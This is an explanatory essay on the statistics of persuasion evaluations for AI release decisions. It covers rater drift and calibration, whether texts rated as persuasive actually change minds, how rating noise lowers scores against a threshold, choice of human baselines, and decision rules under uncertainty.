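Q is the quality of the text, S is the severity of the rater, and F is the difficulty of getting score k rather than the score below it. The logarithm puts all three on one scale. For example, a text might have a quality of 1.0, and the step from 3 to 4 a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.3, so a 4 is e^0.3 = 1.35 times as likely as a 3. For a stricter rater with a severity of 0.8, it is −0.3, so a 4 is 0.74 times as likely as a 3.

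As with the Bradley-Terry model, a computer estimates these values from the results. If one rater keeps giving 3s to texts that others score as 4s, that rater's estimated severity rises, and so does the estimated persuasiveness of texts that only this rater scored.

The calculation works only if the ratings overlap. If the January panel rates only January's texts and the June panel only June's, lower scores in June could mean weaker texts or stricter raters, and no statistical method can separate the two explanations. Baird and colleagues had this problem when comparing teams of markers. Each marker belonged to only one team, so the data formed disconnected groups and they couldn't use this method to estimate team effects.

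The model also depends on strong assumptions. It treats quality as a single dimension and assumes that a rater's judgement of one text doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that raters keep the same order from strictest to most lenient whatever they are reading, which rules out a rater who is harsh on emotional stories but generous to statistics, or who likes only arguments from the left. Researchers who think that audiences truly differ would consider those patterns the most informative part of the data. The basic version also leaves out drift, because it gives each rater one severity for the entire period. Newer versions estimate a separate severity for each day or session, which requires more ratings.

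A Rasch model can give misleading results when it fits the data poorly. Baird and colleagues used one and found large differences between markers, but an unusually high proportion of pupils had marks that didn't fit the model. A different analysis of the same exams found that markers accounted for a small part of the variation in scores. In a set of psychology answers that several people had marked, their share was between 1% and 9%, depending on the question. A developer that adjusts its ratings with a Rasch model should therefore publish the model's fit along with the adjusted scores.

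### Calibration step by step

Exam boards have developed ways to keep marks comparable, and most of them could work for persuasion tests.

In calibration, new raters score texts that already have agreed scores, then see those scores and the reasons for them. On a six-point essay scale, an exam board may accept only people who match the agreed score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and miss by more than a point on no more than two. Exam boards can define a correct mark, but an agreed persuasiveness score is only the opinion of whoever set it, so strict training may teach raters the developer's taste. Trainers can also introduce differences between raters. Baird and colleagues cite a study in which the group markers trained with affected how strict they were, even though examiners had set the correct marks centrally.

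The tester then mixes anchor texts, which are the same in every round, with the new ones. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) had experienced readers choose benchmark essays for the Advanced Placement exam and agree on their scores. All the other readers then received copies. Each ordinary essay got only one rating, but the shared benchmarks made it possible to compare the readers.

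Suppose a persuasion test has 10 anchor texts, which average 3.40 in January and 3.16 in June. The raters seem to have become 0.24 points stricter, so the tester adds 0.24 to the new model's average. If the changes in the anchors' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of this correction is 0.4 ÷ √10 = 0.13 points, about half the size of the correction. With 40 anchors, it would be 0.06.

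The anchors should include old AI texts as well as human ones. If ratings of both kinds fall by a quarter of a point, the raters have probably become stricter in general. If only the ratings of the AI texts fall, the raters' taste for AI prose has probably changed. Adding a quarter of a point to the new model's score to offset the drop would then be a mistake if the public's taste has changed in the same way. Testers should also keep the anchors unpublished so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

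Testers can also link panels by bringing back some of the same raters. If 20 of January's raters return in June alongside 80 new ones, and all 100 score the anchors, the tester can see whether the newcomers differ from the people they replaced. A handful of returning raters would be too few, because individual raters changed so much in the exam studies. Earlier estimates of the returning raters' severity may also be out of date. In a clinical skills exam, Harik and colleagues (2009) found that correcting scores for each rater's severity helped when the estimates were up to one or two months old. After five or six months, the corrections could do more harm than good.

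Checking raters' work during a round can reveal problems before the round ends. English exam boards mix answers that the chief examiner has already marked into each marker's work, and supervisors re-mark some answers. A supervisor who can see the first mark tends to agree with it, so second raters in a persuasion test shouldn't see earlier scores.

Some kinds of drift are hard to catch this way. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters whose behaviour changed in known ways and tried to identify them with a Rasch model. The method worked fairly well for raters who were unusually strict or lenient near the beginning or end of the rating period, or who began to favour the middle or the extremes of the scale, particularly if the change was moderate or large. It detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time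 only when they were very large.

Telling raters that they have drifted may not help much either. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) gave such feedback to the leaders of marking groups, who passed it on. The raters moved towards the average, but the comparison with a control group failed, probably because the leaders let the two conditions mix. If raters agree more because they know someone is comparing them, their agreement is also weaker evidence about the texts.

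The most direct safeguard against a change in what ratings mean is to score old texts again alongside new ones. Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes how exam programmes do this. Raters later rescore a sample of earlier answers, which contains either equal numbers from each score or the same mix of scores as before. Equal numbers would be more useful for a threshold of 95%, because they ensure that the sample contains enough texts at the top of the scale.

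Correcting for changes in how raters score can change decisions about individuals. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, raters rescored the first year's answers to an American state test, and researchers used the results to adjust the second year's scores. On the writing test, the adjustment changed which pupils the state would classify as proficient. Raters had not become consistently stricter or more lenient across grades and subjects, so a single fixed correction would not have worked.

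The simplest approach for a persuasion test would be to have the current panel rescore the entire human baseline each time. With 100 human texts and eight raters for each, that takes 800 extra ratings, a modest number next to OpenAI's 3,000 evaluations for ChangeMyView. Rescoring would correct the threshold for differences in strictness between this year's raters and last year's, but not for differences in how much they like AI prose.

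## Do texts that are rated persuasive change more minds?

Even if a developer kept its raters' standards steady, their ratings would be poor evidence of danger unless the texts they rated highly also changed more minds. Communication researchers have argued about this for almost twenty years, mostly over anti-smoking advertisements. They broadly agree that people who find a message persuasive are more likely to hold the attitude it recommends, but disagree about whether a message with a high average rating persuades more people than one with a low average. A developer that compares a model's ratings with a threshold has to assume that it does.

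### A correlation of 0.41

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, noted that researchers had assumed ratings were valid without demonstrating it. They combined 40 results on the relationship between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, and found a correlation of 0.41. Differences in ratings would account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes (0.41 squared). The correlation seemed to depend on features of the studies, but which features mattered varied with the method of analysis.

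The 0.41 is also an estimate of how strong the correlation would be if neither questionnaire contained random error. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of ratings × reliability of attitude measure)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.33 rises to 0.41 after correction. A developer has to use imperfect questionnaires, so its ratings would correlate less strongly with attitudes than the corrected figure implies.

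People might adopt a view because a message impressed them, or call the message impressive because they have just adopted its view. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) compared these explanations in five studies with 902 people in total, and the data consistently favoured the first. But prior agreement with a message could produce both the high rating and the favourable attitude.

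### How often the higher-rated message wins

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe asked how often the higher-rated of two messages is also the more effective one. He gathered 35 studies, with 151 pairs of messages, that had one group of people rate the messages and measured the messages' effects on another group. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

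If the 151 pairs were independent, the standard error would be about four percentage points, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a study with three messages contributes three overlapping pairs.

O'Keefe also ranked each study's messages by rating and by effect, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.05. The success rate was still above half, probably because the ratings predicted effects better in studies with many messages than in those with two or three. A study with many messages supplies many pairs but only one correlation, so it counts for more in the success rate than in the average correlation.

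Several researchers replied the same year. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Seth Noar, Joshua Barker and Marco Yzer objected that the 35 studies had asked very different rating questions, and that the designs of some studies may have made ratings look less accurate than they are.

The objection about questions is reasonable, since wording can change how people rate a message. But it doesn't help a developer who writes a new question and can't know whether it is a good one.

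The objection about design could matter a good deal if the studies measured effects on too few people. Suppose message A is more effective than message B by 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers show each message to 100 people. By chance, B will come out ahead in about 24% of such experiments. Even if the higher-rated message were always the more effective one, ratings would match the experimental results only 76% of the time. If it were the more effective one 65% of the time, ratings would match the results 58% of the time, which is O'Keefe's figure. On these assumptions, ratings are somewhat more accurate than his review suggests, but they are still wrong about a third of the time.

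### Comparing people and comparing messages

Defenders of ratings also pointed to correlations like the 0.41. Noar and colleagues combined six studies that had followed people after they rated messages about tobacco, and found that the ratings predicted intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and attempts to stop smoking (0.20).

In 2019 O'Keefe replied that no such correlation can validate a ranking of messages, because it compares people rather than messages. It shows that smokers who rate a message highly are more likely to quit than smokers who rate it poorly. A campaign designer or an AI developer needs to know whether messages with higher average ratings make more people quit.

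The following invented figures illustrate his point. Three people read message A and three others read message B. Each person rates their message and then reports how far their attitude moved towards its position.

| Message | Ratings | Average rating | Change in each reader's attitude | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Among the readers of each message, those who rated it one point higher also changed their attitudes by one point more, so the correlation between rating and attitude change is 1. But a designer who chose the message with the higher average rating would choose A, which changed attitudes half as much as B.

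Pooling all the readers doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In this example the correlation across all six people is −0.2, which would at least be a warning. But in another example O'Keefe constructed, with five readers for each message, the correlation across all ten was 0.94, even though the message with the higher average rating (70 against 65) had the smaller average effect (65 against 70). He used a passage from his own 2018 article to show how easily researchers confuse the two kinds of correlation.

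O'Keefe suggested that ratings may mostly show who is ready to change. For example, a smoker who has already set a date to quit might think an anti-smoking advertisement makes a good case, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. If the first has quit six months later and the second hasn't, their ratings will have predicted what each did, even if the advertisement influenced neither of them.

O'Keefe cited studies that fit this explanation. People who had received the HPV vaccine gave better ratings to messages promoting it, and beer advertisements got higher effectiveness ratings from people who drank more often. If people rate political messages in the same way, a text's score depends partly on how many raters already agreed with it.

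O'Keefe's argument shows that correlations across people can't establish that ratings rank messages correctly. To show that ratings rank them incorrectly, he had to rely on his review of the 151 pairs.

An earlier study by Cappella and two colleagues came closer to the comparison that O'Keefe wanted. In the National Communication Association's *Efficient Campaign Evaluation*, more than 1,000 American smokers each watched and rated four anti-smoking advertisements from a set of 100. The researchers averaged the ratings of each advertisement, about 40 in all, and used those averages in place of each smoker's own opinion. Smokers who had seen better-rated advertisements reported a stronger desire to quit, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each smoker had wanted to quit beforehand.

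O'Keefe objected that the study couldn't compare the effects of individual advertisements, because each smoker saw four before answering. But the researchers picked each smoker's four at random, so smokers who were ready to quit were no more likely to see the highly rated ones. The result is therefore good evidence that better-rated advertisements work better on average, at least at changing smokers' intentions soon after watching.

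### Trials that measured both

More recent trials have randomly assigned people to messages and measured both ratings and effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites one of these trials, by Ma and colleagues, as evidence against the critics.

Ma and colleagues recruited 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who vaped or were open to vaping. At each of three weekly visits, the adolescents watched three short videos. One group saw advertisements about damage to health, another advertisements about addiction, and a control group neutral text about how companies make vaping products. The adolescents rated the videos in two ways, and a week after the last videos they reported how open they were to vaping.

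| Videos | Rating of the effect on oneself (1 to 5) | Rating of the video (1 to 5) | Openness to vaping at the end (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health damage | 3.99 | 4.32 | 2.16 |
| Addiction | 3.80 | 4.23 | 2.21 |
| Neutral | 2.91 | 4.03 | 2.36 |

Both kinds of rating, collected at the first visit, put the three groups in the right order. The advertisements clearly beat the neutral videos in ratings and in effect, but that is an easy comparison. The harder comparison, between the two campaigns, is inconclusive. The health advertisements got significantly better ratings, but the difference in openness to vaping was only 0.05 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. Researchers would need roughly 6,000 adolescents in each group to detect so small a difference reliably.

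The ratings also exaggerated the size of the effect. Compared with the neutral videos, the advertisements scored 0.89 standard deviations higher on the question about their effect on the viewer, but reduced openness to vaping by only 0.17 standard deviations. The neutral videos, which were narrated text partly adapted from Wikipedia, averaged 4.03 out of 5 on the question about whether the video itself was convincing, powerful and so on. A developer with a threshold of 4.0 on that question would have classified them as dangerously persuasive.

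Adolescents who gave higher ratings at the first visit were less open to vaping throughout the trial. This is another correlation across people, so O'Keefe's explanation applies. Ma and colleagues first measured openness after showing the first videos, and adolescents who were already unlikely to vape may have approved of advertisements that matched their views.

A message's rating seems to reflect both its influence and what the rater already believed. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, used five rounds of surveys from a national campaign against youth smoking, with 1,128 participants. Higher ratings in one round predicted more agreement in the next round with the beliefs the campaign was promoting, but that agreement also predicted higher ratings later.

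*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a test much closer to a developer's problem. The researchers first had people rate many short messages about preventing infection, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. They then showed each of four messages to a separate group. All four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than seeing no message did, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. A message based on reciprocity seemed to do better at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later.

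Most of these studies measured attitudes or intentions rather than behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of different versions was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that holds for political texts too, a test of attitudes may be good enough to rank them by their effect on behaviour, and the weaker assumption is that texts with higher ratings change attitudes more.

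### Can professionals predict what will persuade?

If ratings are unreliable because ordinary people judge persuasion poorly, a developer might hire people who write political messages for a living. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these professionals would do better.

The researchers collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security, from sources that included voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message argued for legalising cannabis by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 23,167 people took part in an experiment to measure the messages' effects. Some read messages on three issues and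 others read none, and then everyone gave their opinions on the issues.

The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Members of the public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue improved the predictions.

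Chance probably explains some of the poor performance. The experiment produced 67,215 answers, fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group, so the estimated effect of any one message was quite uncertain. Even someone who knew the true effects would have predicted some of the estimates wrongly. But this uncertainty should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain why professionals had so little advantage over the public.

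The practitioners made forecasts rather than rating texts on a scale, but a rater who answers "Would this persuade others?" is also making a forecast, usually with less experience.

Forecasters did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. The predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But with only seven messages, a few lucky guesses could make a large difference. All the groups also overestimated the effects, partly because the messages hardly affected Democrats. Overestimates matter more when predictions are compared with a threshold than when they are used to rank messages.

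### Ratings and belief change in studies of language models

Studies of language models have mostly measured either ratings or changes in belief, so they provide little direct evidence on whether texts rated more persuasive change more minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured attitudes directly because, as it points out, people can like a message more without changing their minds.

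*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined experiments that measured different outcomes, such as ratings, support for a policy and compliance with a request. It warns that ratings may overstate persuasion, because people give answers they think are socially acceptable or respond to a situation they are only imagining. It therefore used only one outcome from each experiment, the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. This was sensible for estimating how persuasive the models are, but it discards the comparison between ratings and effects in any experiment that measured both.

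In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants then read three comments from ChangeMyView, gave their view again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

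Participants often kept their original view, though those who changed it sometimes changed it a lot. They also disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, and some gave the top rank to a comment that others ranked last.

Participants read all three comments before giving their view again, so the study can't show whether the comments they found most convincing also moved them the most. Pohl and colleagues have released their data, and other researchers could check whether people moved in the direction of the comment they ranked first. Even a clear result would be another correlation across people, because someone already leaning towards one side may prefer a comment that supports it. To test the comments themselves, researchers would have to show each one to a separate group, as in the COVID-19 study.

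*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with participant-verified reports of whether their own views changed. It also varies whether a model answers as the person reading the argument or as an observer, the role OpenAI's evaluators had.

### Deltas on Reddit

ChangeMyView posters award a delta to a comment that changes their mind. A delta is better evidence that the comment persuaded someone than a stranger's rating is, but it is still a public statement, and nobody measures the poster's opinion before and after.

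A delta can also mark a small concession. In one discussion, a poster argued that schools should pay teachers more if their subjects are in high demand. Another user suggested raising pay for all teachers instead. The poster agreed that all teachers should be paid well and awarded a delta, without clearly giving up the original idea. Posters on this forum have invited people to challenge their views, which makes them more open to persuasion than most people a propagandist targets.

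Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to test language models in real discussions. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short summary of the results, they posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the forum's users. They commented on 1,061 posts, but users later deleted more than half of those posts, leaving 478 for the analysis.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. For the third condition, the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

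| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

All three AI conditions did much better than the forum's human users. Personal information made little difference, and the model that imitated successful comments did worst of the three.

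The comparison with people is less controlled than the one between the AI conditions. The researchers randomised posts among the three conditions, but the human commenters chose which posts to reply to and how much effort to make. The AI system also wrote 16 drafts for each post and had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, which few human users would do. Because the researchers posted only the winning drafts, the experiment doesn't show whether those were the drafts most likely to earn a delta.

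The experiment also shows how much a "persuasiveness percentile" depends on its definition. The researchers put the generic condition in the 98th percentile by comparing its success rate with those of individual forum users. OpenAI's statistic compares random pairs of replies. If a tester drew one generic AI comment and one human comment at random, only the AI comment would have earned a delta in 16.3% of draws, and only the human one in 2.2%. The other 81.4% would be ties, nearly always because neither comment earned a delta. The AI's probability of superiority would be 57% with ties counted as half, or 88% with ties left out. Both figures are below OpenAI's 95% mark, while the researchers' percentile is above it.

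The posters never agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum once it was over. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users were angry that strangers had profiled them and secretly tried to change their opinions. The researchers then decided not to publish the study, so only the short summary of its results is available. A developer could not responsibly repeat the experiment before each release.

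Deltas that posters have already awarded offer an ethical way to check ratings. Evaluators could grade old human replies to the same post without knowing which had earned a delta. If they graded the replies that had earned deltas no higher than the others, their grades for a model's replies would be weak evidence that the model could change a poster's mind. OpenAI already had human replies from the forum and people to grade them, but its reports don't include this check.

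## How reliable is a pass or fail decision based on ratings?

Even if higher-rated texts changed more minds, a developer could still misclassify a model, because each test covers a limited number of texts and individual ratings contain errors. The limited sample can raise or lower a model's score by chance. Rating errors are worse for safety because they consistently lower the scores of persuasive models, which makes those models more likely to pass.

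### How noise lowers a high score

Suppose a model would have a 97% probability of superiority over human writers if thousands of people rated every text, but the developer can afford only one rater per text. Some human texts go to generous raters, and some of the model's texts go to strict ones. These differences between raters roughly cancel out in the two averages, but they spread out the individual scores. The human and model scores then overlap more, so the model's texts outscore human texts less often.

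Medical researchers have the same problem with tests that separate sick people from healthy ones. They often judge a test by the chance that a random patient has a higher reading than a random healthy person, which is also a probability of superiority. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give a formula, which they credit to a researcher named Faraggi, for how far measurement error lowers this figure. In terms of reliability, it is:

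observed value = Φ(√r × Φ⁻¹(true value))

Here r is the reliability of each text's score, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For a true value of 97%, that position is 1.88. If r is 0.3, multiplying 1.88 by the square root of r, 0.55, gives 1.03, which Φ converts back into 85%. The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread and that the rating errors are independent.

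Averaging several raters raises r, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and so reduces the loss. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, the observed values are:

| True value | 1 rater per text | 5 raters | 8 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 90% | 76% | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| 95% | 82% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| 97% | 85% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

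The meaning of a 95% release threshold depends on the number of raters per text. To score 95%, a model needs a true value of about 97% with eight raters per text, but 99.9% with one. Two developers could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach opposite decisions because one paid for more raters. A developer that wants its model to pass also has an incentive to hire fewer raters, since this lowers both the model's score and the cost of the test.

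OpenAI's reported range of 80 to 90% for its o1 models on ChangeMyView is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many graders rated each reply. If each reply had one grade with a reliability of 0.3, the true values would be about 94 to 99%, mostly above the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion. With eight graders per reply, they would be 83 to 93%, all below that threshold.

OpenAI defined its statistic by how a random reply "is rated", which can fairly be read to mean that a figure based on single ratings is correct by definition. On that reading, the statistic depends partly on how consistent the raters are, so a developer would need a different threshold for each panel.

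Rosner and colleagues show how to correct for the error if some items have been measured more than once. They tried this on data from 1,209 Swiss women, using a urine test for recent painkiller use to identify those with signs of kidney trouble. The correction raised the test's score from 0.589 to 0.618 and widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.537–0.640 to 0.549–0.684.

The correction is much less certain for a score close to 100%. An observed 85% from single ratings becomes 99% if the reliability is 0.2 but 95% if it is 0.4, and the two reliabilities could easily be confused in a small study. A developer can also overestimate the reliability by pooling human and model texts. The formula requires the reliability among texts from the same source, and pooling counts the gap between the two groups as real variation. In the example with a true value of 97%, pooling would raise the reliability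 of a single rating from 0.3 to 0.54, and the "corrected" score would be only 92%. Hiring more raters is safer than relying on a large correction.

### Why many ratings can carry little information

The number of ratings also affects how much a score varies by chance. OpenAI didn't explain how it divided its 3,000 ChangeMyView evaluations, so the structures below are only examples.

If the 3,000 ratings formed 1,500 independent pairs, each with one human and one model reply, a score of 85% would have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,500), or 0.9 percentage points. But pairs are rarely independent, because one evaluator may judge ten of them and dislike the model's style in all ten, or ten pairs may concern the same post, on which the model happens to have a good argument.

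Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster contains N results with a correlation of ρ (rho) between them, the cluster is worth only this many independent results:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2, ten pairs give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, so the 1,500 pairs are equivalent to 536 independent pairs and the standard error rises to 1.5 points. Doubling the pairs in each cluster would reduce it only to 1.4, while doubling the number of clusters would reduce it to 1.1. Extra money is therefore better spent on new posts and new evaluators than on more ratings from the same people.

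*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which ten ratings of the same item by one language model provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the most consistent model, ten further ratings added almost nothing. Human raters vary more, but treating clustered ratings as independent can still make a test look far more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a finding by Miller that standard errors can more than triple once researchers account for repeated sampling of the same item.

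A small human baseline makes the score less certain, however many ratings the developer collects, because a different sample of human texts would have been slightly more or less persuasive. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a score of 85% has a standard error of at least 2.7 points with a baseline of 50 human texts, and at least 1.3 points with 200.

Standard errors can also mislead when a score is close to 100%. If a model wins all 30 of its comparisons, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true win rate of 91% would win all 30 about one time in 17. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

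### Three instances out of twelve

The same uncertainty affects experiments that measure opinions directly. OpenAI rated the text version of GPT-4o medium for persuasion after the model's articles and chats "exceeded" those of professional writers in three of twelve instances. How surprising this result is depends on what OpenAI meant by "exceeded".

Each instance may have been a separate statistical test, with a 5% chance of finding an advantage for the model when there was none. Twelve such tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, but three or more only about 2% of the time. In that case, the result would be fairly strong evidence that the model was more persuasive on some topics. The advantage could still be small, because a large experiment can detect a very small difference.

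The other possibility is that the model's estimated effect was simply higher than the professionals' in three instances. A model as persuasive as the professionals would be expected to have the higher estimate in six, and would have it in three or fewer only 7% of the time, so the result would suggest that the model was somewhat less persuasive than they were.

OpenAI's report doesn't settle which is right, because it doesn't mention statistical significance in connection with the three instances.

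A chart in the web version of the report suggests where the number twelve came from. Its labels list three topics (abortion, the minimum wage and immigration), each with three liberal and three conservative results. If the three results are for a human article, an article by the model and a chat with the model, each side of each topic has two comparisons with the human article, which makes twelve in total.

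In that case, the comparisons were not independent, because an unusually weak human article would make both the model's article and its chatbot look more persuasive. If all the effects were equally precise and each came from separate participants, the chance of three or more false positives would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the chance of three or fewer higher estimates would rise from 7% to 11%. Neither change is large, so the meaning of "exceeded" matters much more than this dependence.

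The chart also shows voice test results that OpenAI left out of its text. Judging by the ratios OpenAI reported, the immediate effect was 5.74% for conversations with the model and 8.85% for conversations with a person. For audio clips, it was 6.08% for the model and 7.82% for a person. A week later, the human speakers' effects had mostly faded too, to 1.78% for conversations and 1.19% for clips. The labels give no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether a model as persuasive as the human speakers could have got the same results by chance.

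To support a low rating, a developer should show that any advantage the model has over professional writers is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. Finding no significant difference between them is not enough, because a small experiment may miss a real advantage. Researchers call the recommended test a non-inferiority test when they use it to show that a new product is not meaningfully worse than an old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such tests among the ways to argue that a system is safe.

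### Which people should the model be compared with?

Researchers disagree about whom to use as a human baseline because they want to answer different questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to cover the range of ordinary human ability. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as its expert baseline. OpenAI used forum replies it had selected as persuasive.

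A model's score depends on which human texts it is compared with. Suppose a random text from the model has an 85% chance of being more persuasive than a random text from a set of selected forum replies. Suppose also that persuasiveness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sets, and that texts by typical adults are on average one standard deviation less persuasive than the forum replies.

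| Human baseline | The same model's score |
|---|---|
| Texts by typical adults | 96% |
| Selected forum replies | 85% |
| The best of ten forum replies to each post | 48% |

A threshold of 95% would block the model in the first row and release it in the other two. "The best human attempt" also depends on how many attempts there are, because the best of ten is usually better than the best of two. A developer could make this baseline harder to beat just by recruiting more people.

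A model can also be more persuasive than a person on average and still lose to some of that person's texts, so its win rate against random texts can understate how many people it outperforms. Suppose that half the variation in persuasiveness among the forum replies is between writers and half is among each writer's own replies. A model that beats 85% of random replies would then be more persuasive on average than 98% of the writers. A score of 80 to 90% is therefore weak support for OpenAI's conclusion that o1 did not outperform top human writers. To test that conclusion, OpenAI would have needed several texts by each writer, so that it could compare averages.

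The choice of comparison group should depend on the danger. If the worry is that a small group could produce propaganda without hiring writers, the model is best compared with the writers that group could otherwise afford. The comparison should be with the best professionals if the worry is that a model could persuade people in ways nobody can now. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to stay well below the level of human experts, perhaps by setting the threshold halfway to that level. A developer that followed this advice for persuasion would need to measure ordinary and expert writers on the same scale.

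Outsiders need to know which baseline a developer chose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers that use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. It also warns that small samples produce noisy baselines. The same rules would suit persuasion tests.

### Rare, highly persuasive texts

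A model's average score can hide a few exceptionally persuasive texts. Suppose 99% of a model's texts are exactly as persuasive as human ones, and the remaining 1% are more persuasive than anything a person has written. The model's probability of superiority is 50.5%, which looks harmless. But a propagandist who generates 10,000 messages with it will have about 100 of the exceptional ones. A test of 100 texts from the model would have a 37% chance of including no exceptional ones.

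The propagandist still has to find the exceptional texts. An online campaign can do so by showing each message to a few thousand people and repeating the ones that get the most donations or clicks. A developer that has only ratings has more difficulty finding them. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, gives a formula for how often a test correctly places someone who belongs in the top 5%. For texts, the formula gives about 27% for a single rating with a reliability of 0.3, and about 60% for an average of eight such ratings. Baker recommends a reliability of at least 0.9 for this purpose, which would take 21 such ratings per text. A 1-to-5 scale makes the task harder because a very good text and an extraordinary one both get a 5.

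Developers could look for exceptional texts in two stages. They would first generate many texts for each topic and use quick ratings to pick the most promising, then have a new panel rate those again alongside the best human texts. The second round is necessary because the top scores in a noisy test are usually due partly to chance. If the reliability is 0.3, a text that scored one point above average in the first round can be expected to score only 0.3 points above that average in the second.

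Users may also improve a model after its release. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models, including some they had trained specifically to persuade. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do similar training. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore advises that testers be able to make foreseeable improvements to a model themselves, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

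### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

A developer can mistakenly release a model that is really above the threshold (a false pass) or stop one that is really below it (a false hold). The simplest rule is to compare the measured score with the threshold, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses this rule in an example, where a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the limit is 0.25. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the true risk could plausibly be above the limit.

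A more cautious developer would compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit, the highest true score reasonably consistent with the result. A one-sided 95% limit is the measured score plus 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 1.5 points, this adds about 2.5 points, so a model must score below about 92.5% to pass a threshold of 95%. The table shows how often each rule would release a model.

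| True score | Measured score must be below 95% | Upper limit must be below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 92% | 98% | 64% |
| 94% | 75% | 16% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 96% | 25% | 1% |
| 97% | 9% | 0.1% |

The second rule prevents nearly all false passes but would hold back more than a third of models with a true score of 92%. Four times as many independent comparisons would halve the standard error, and 99% of such models would then pass.

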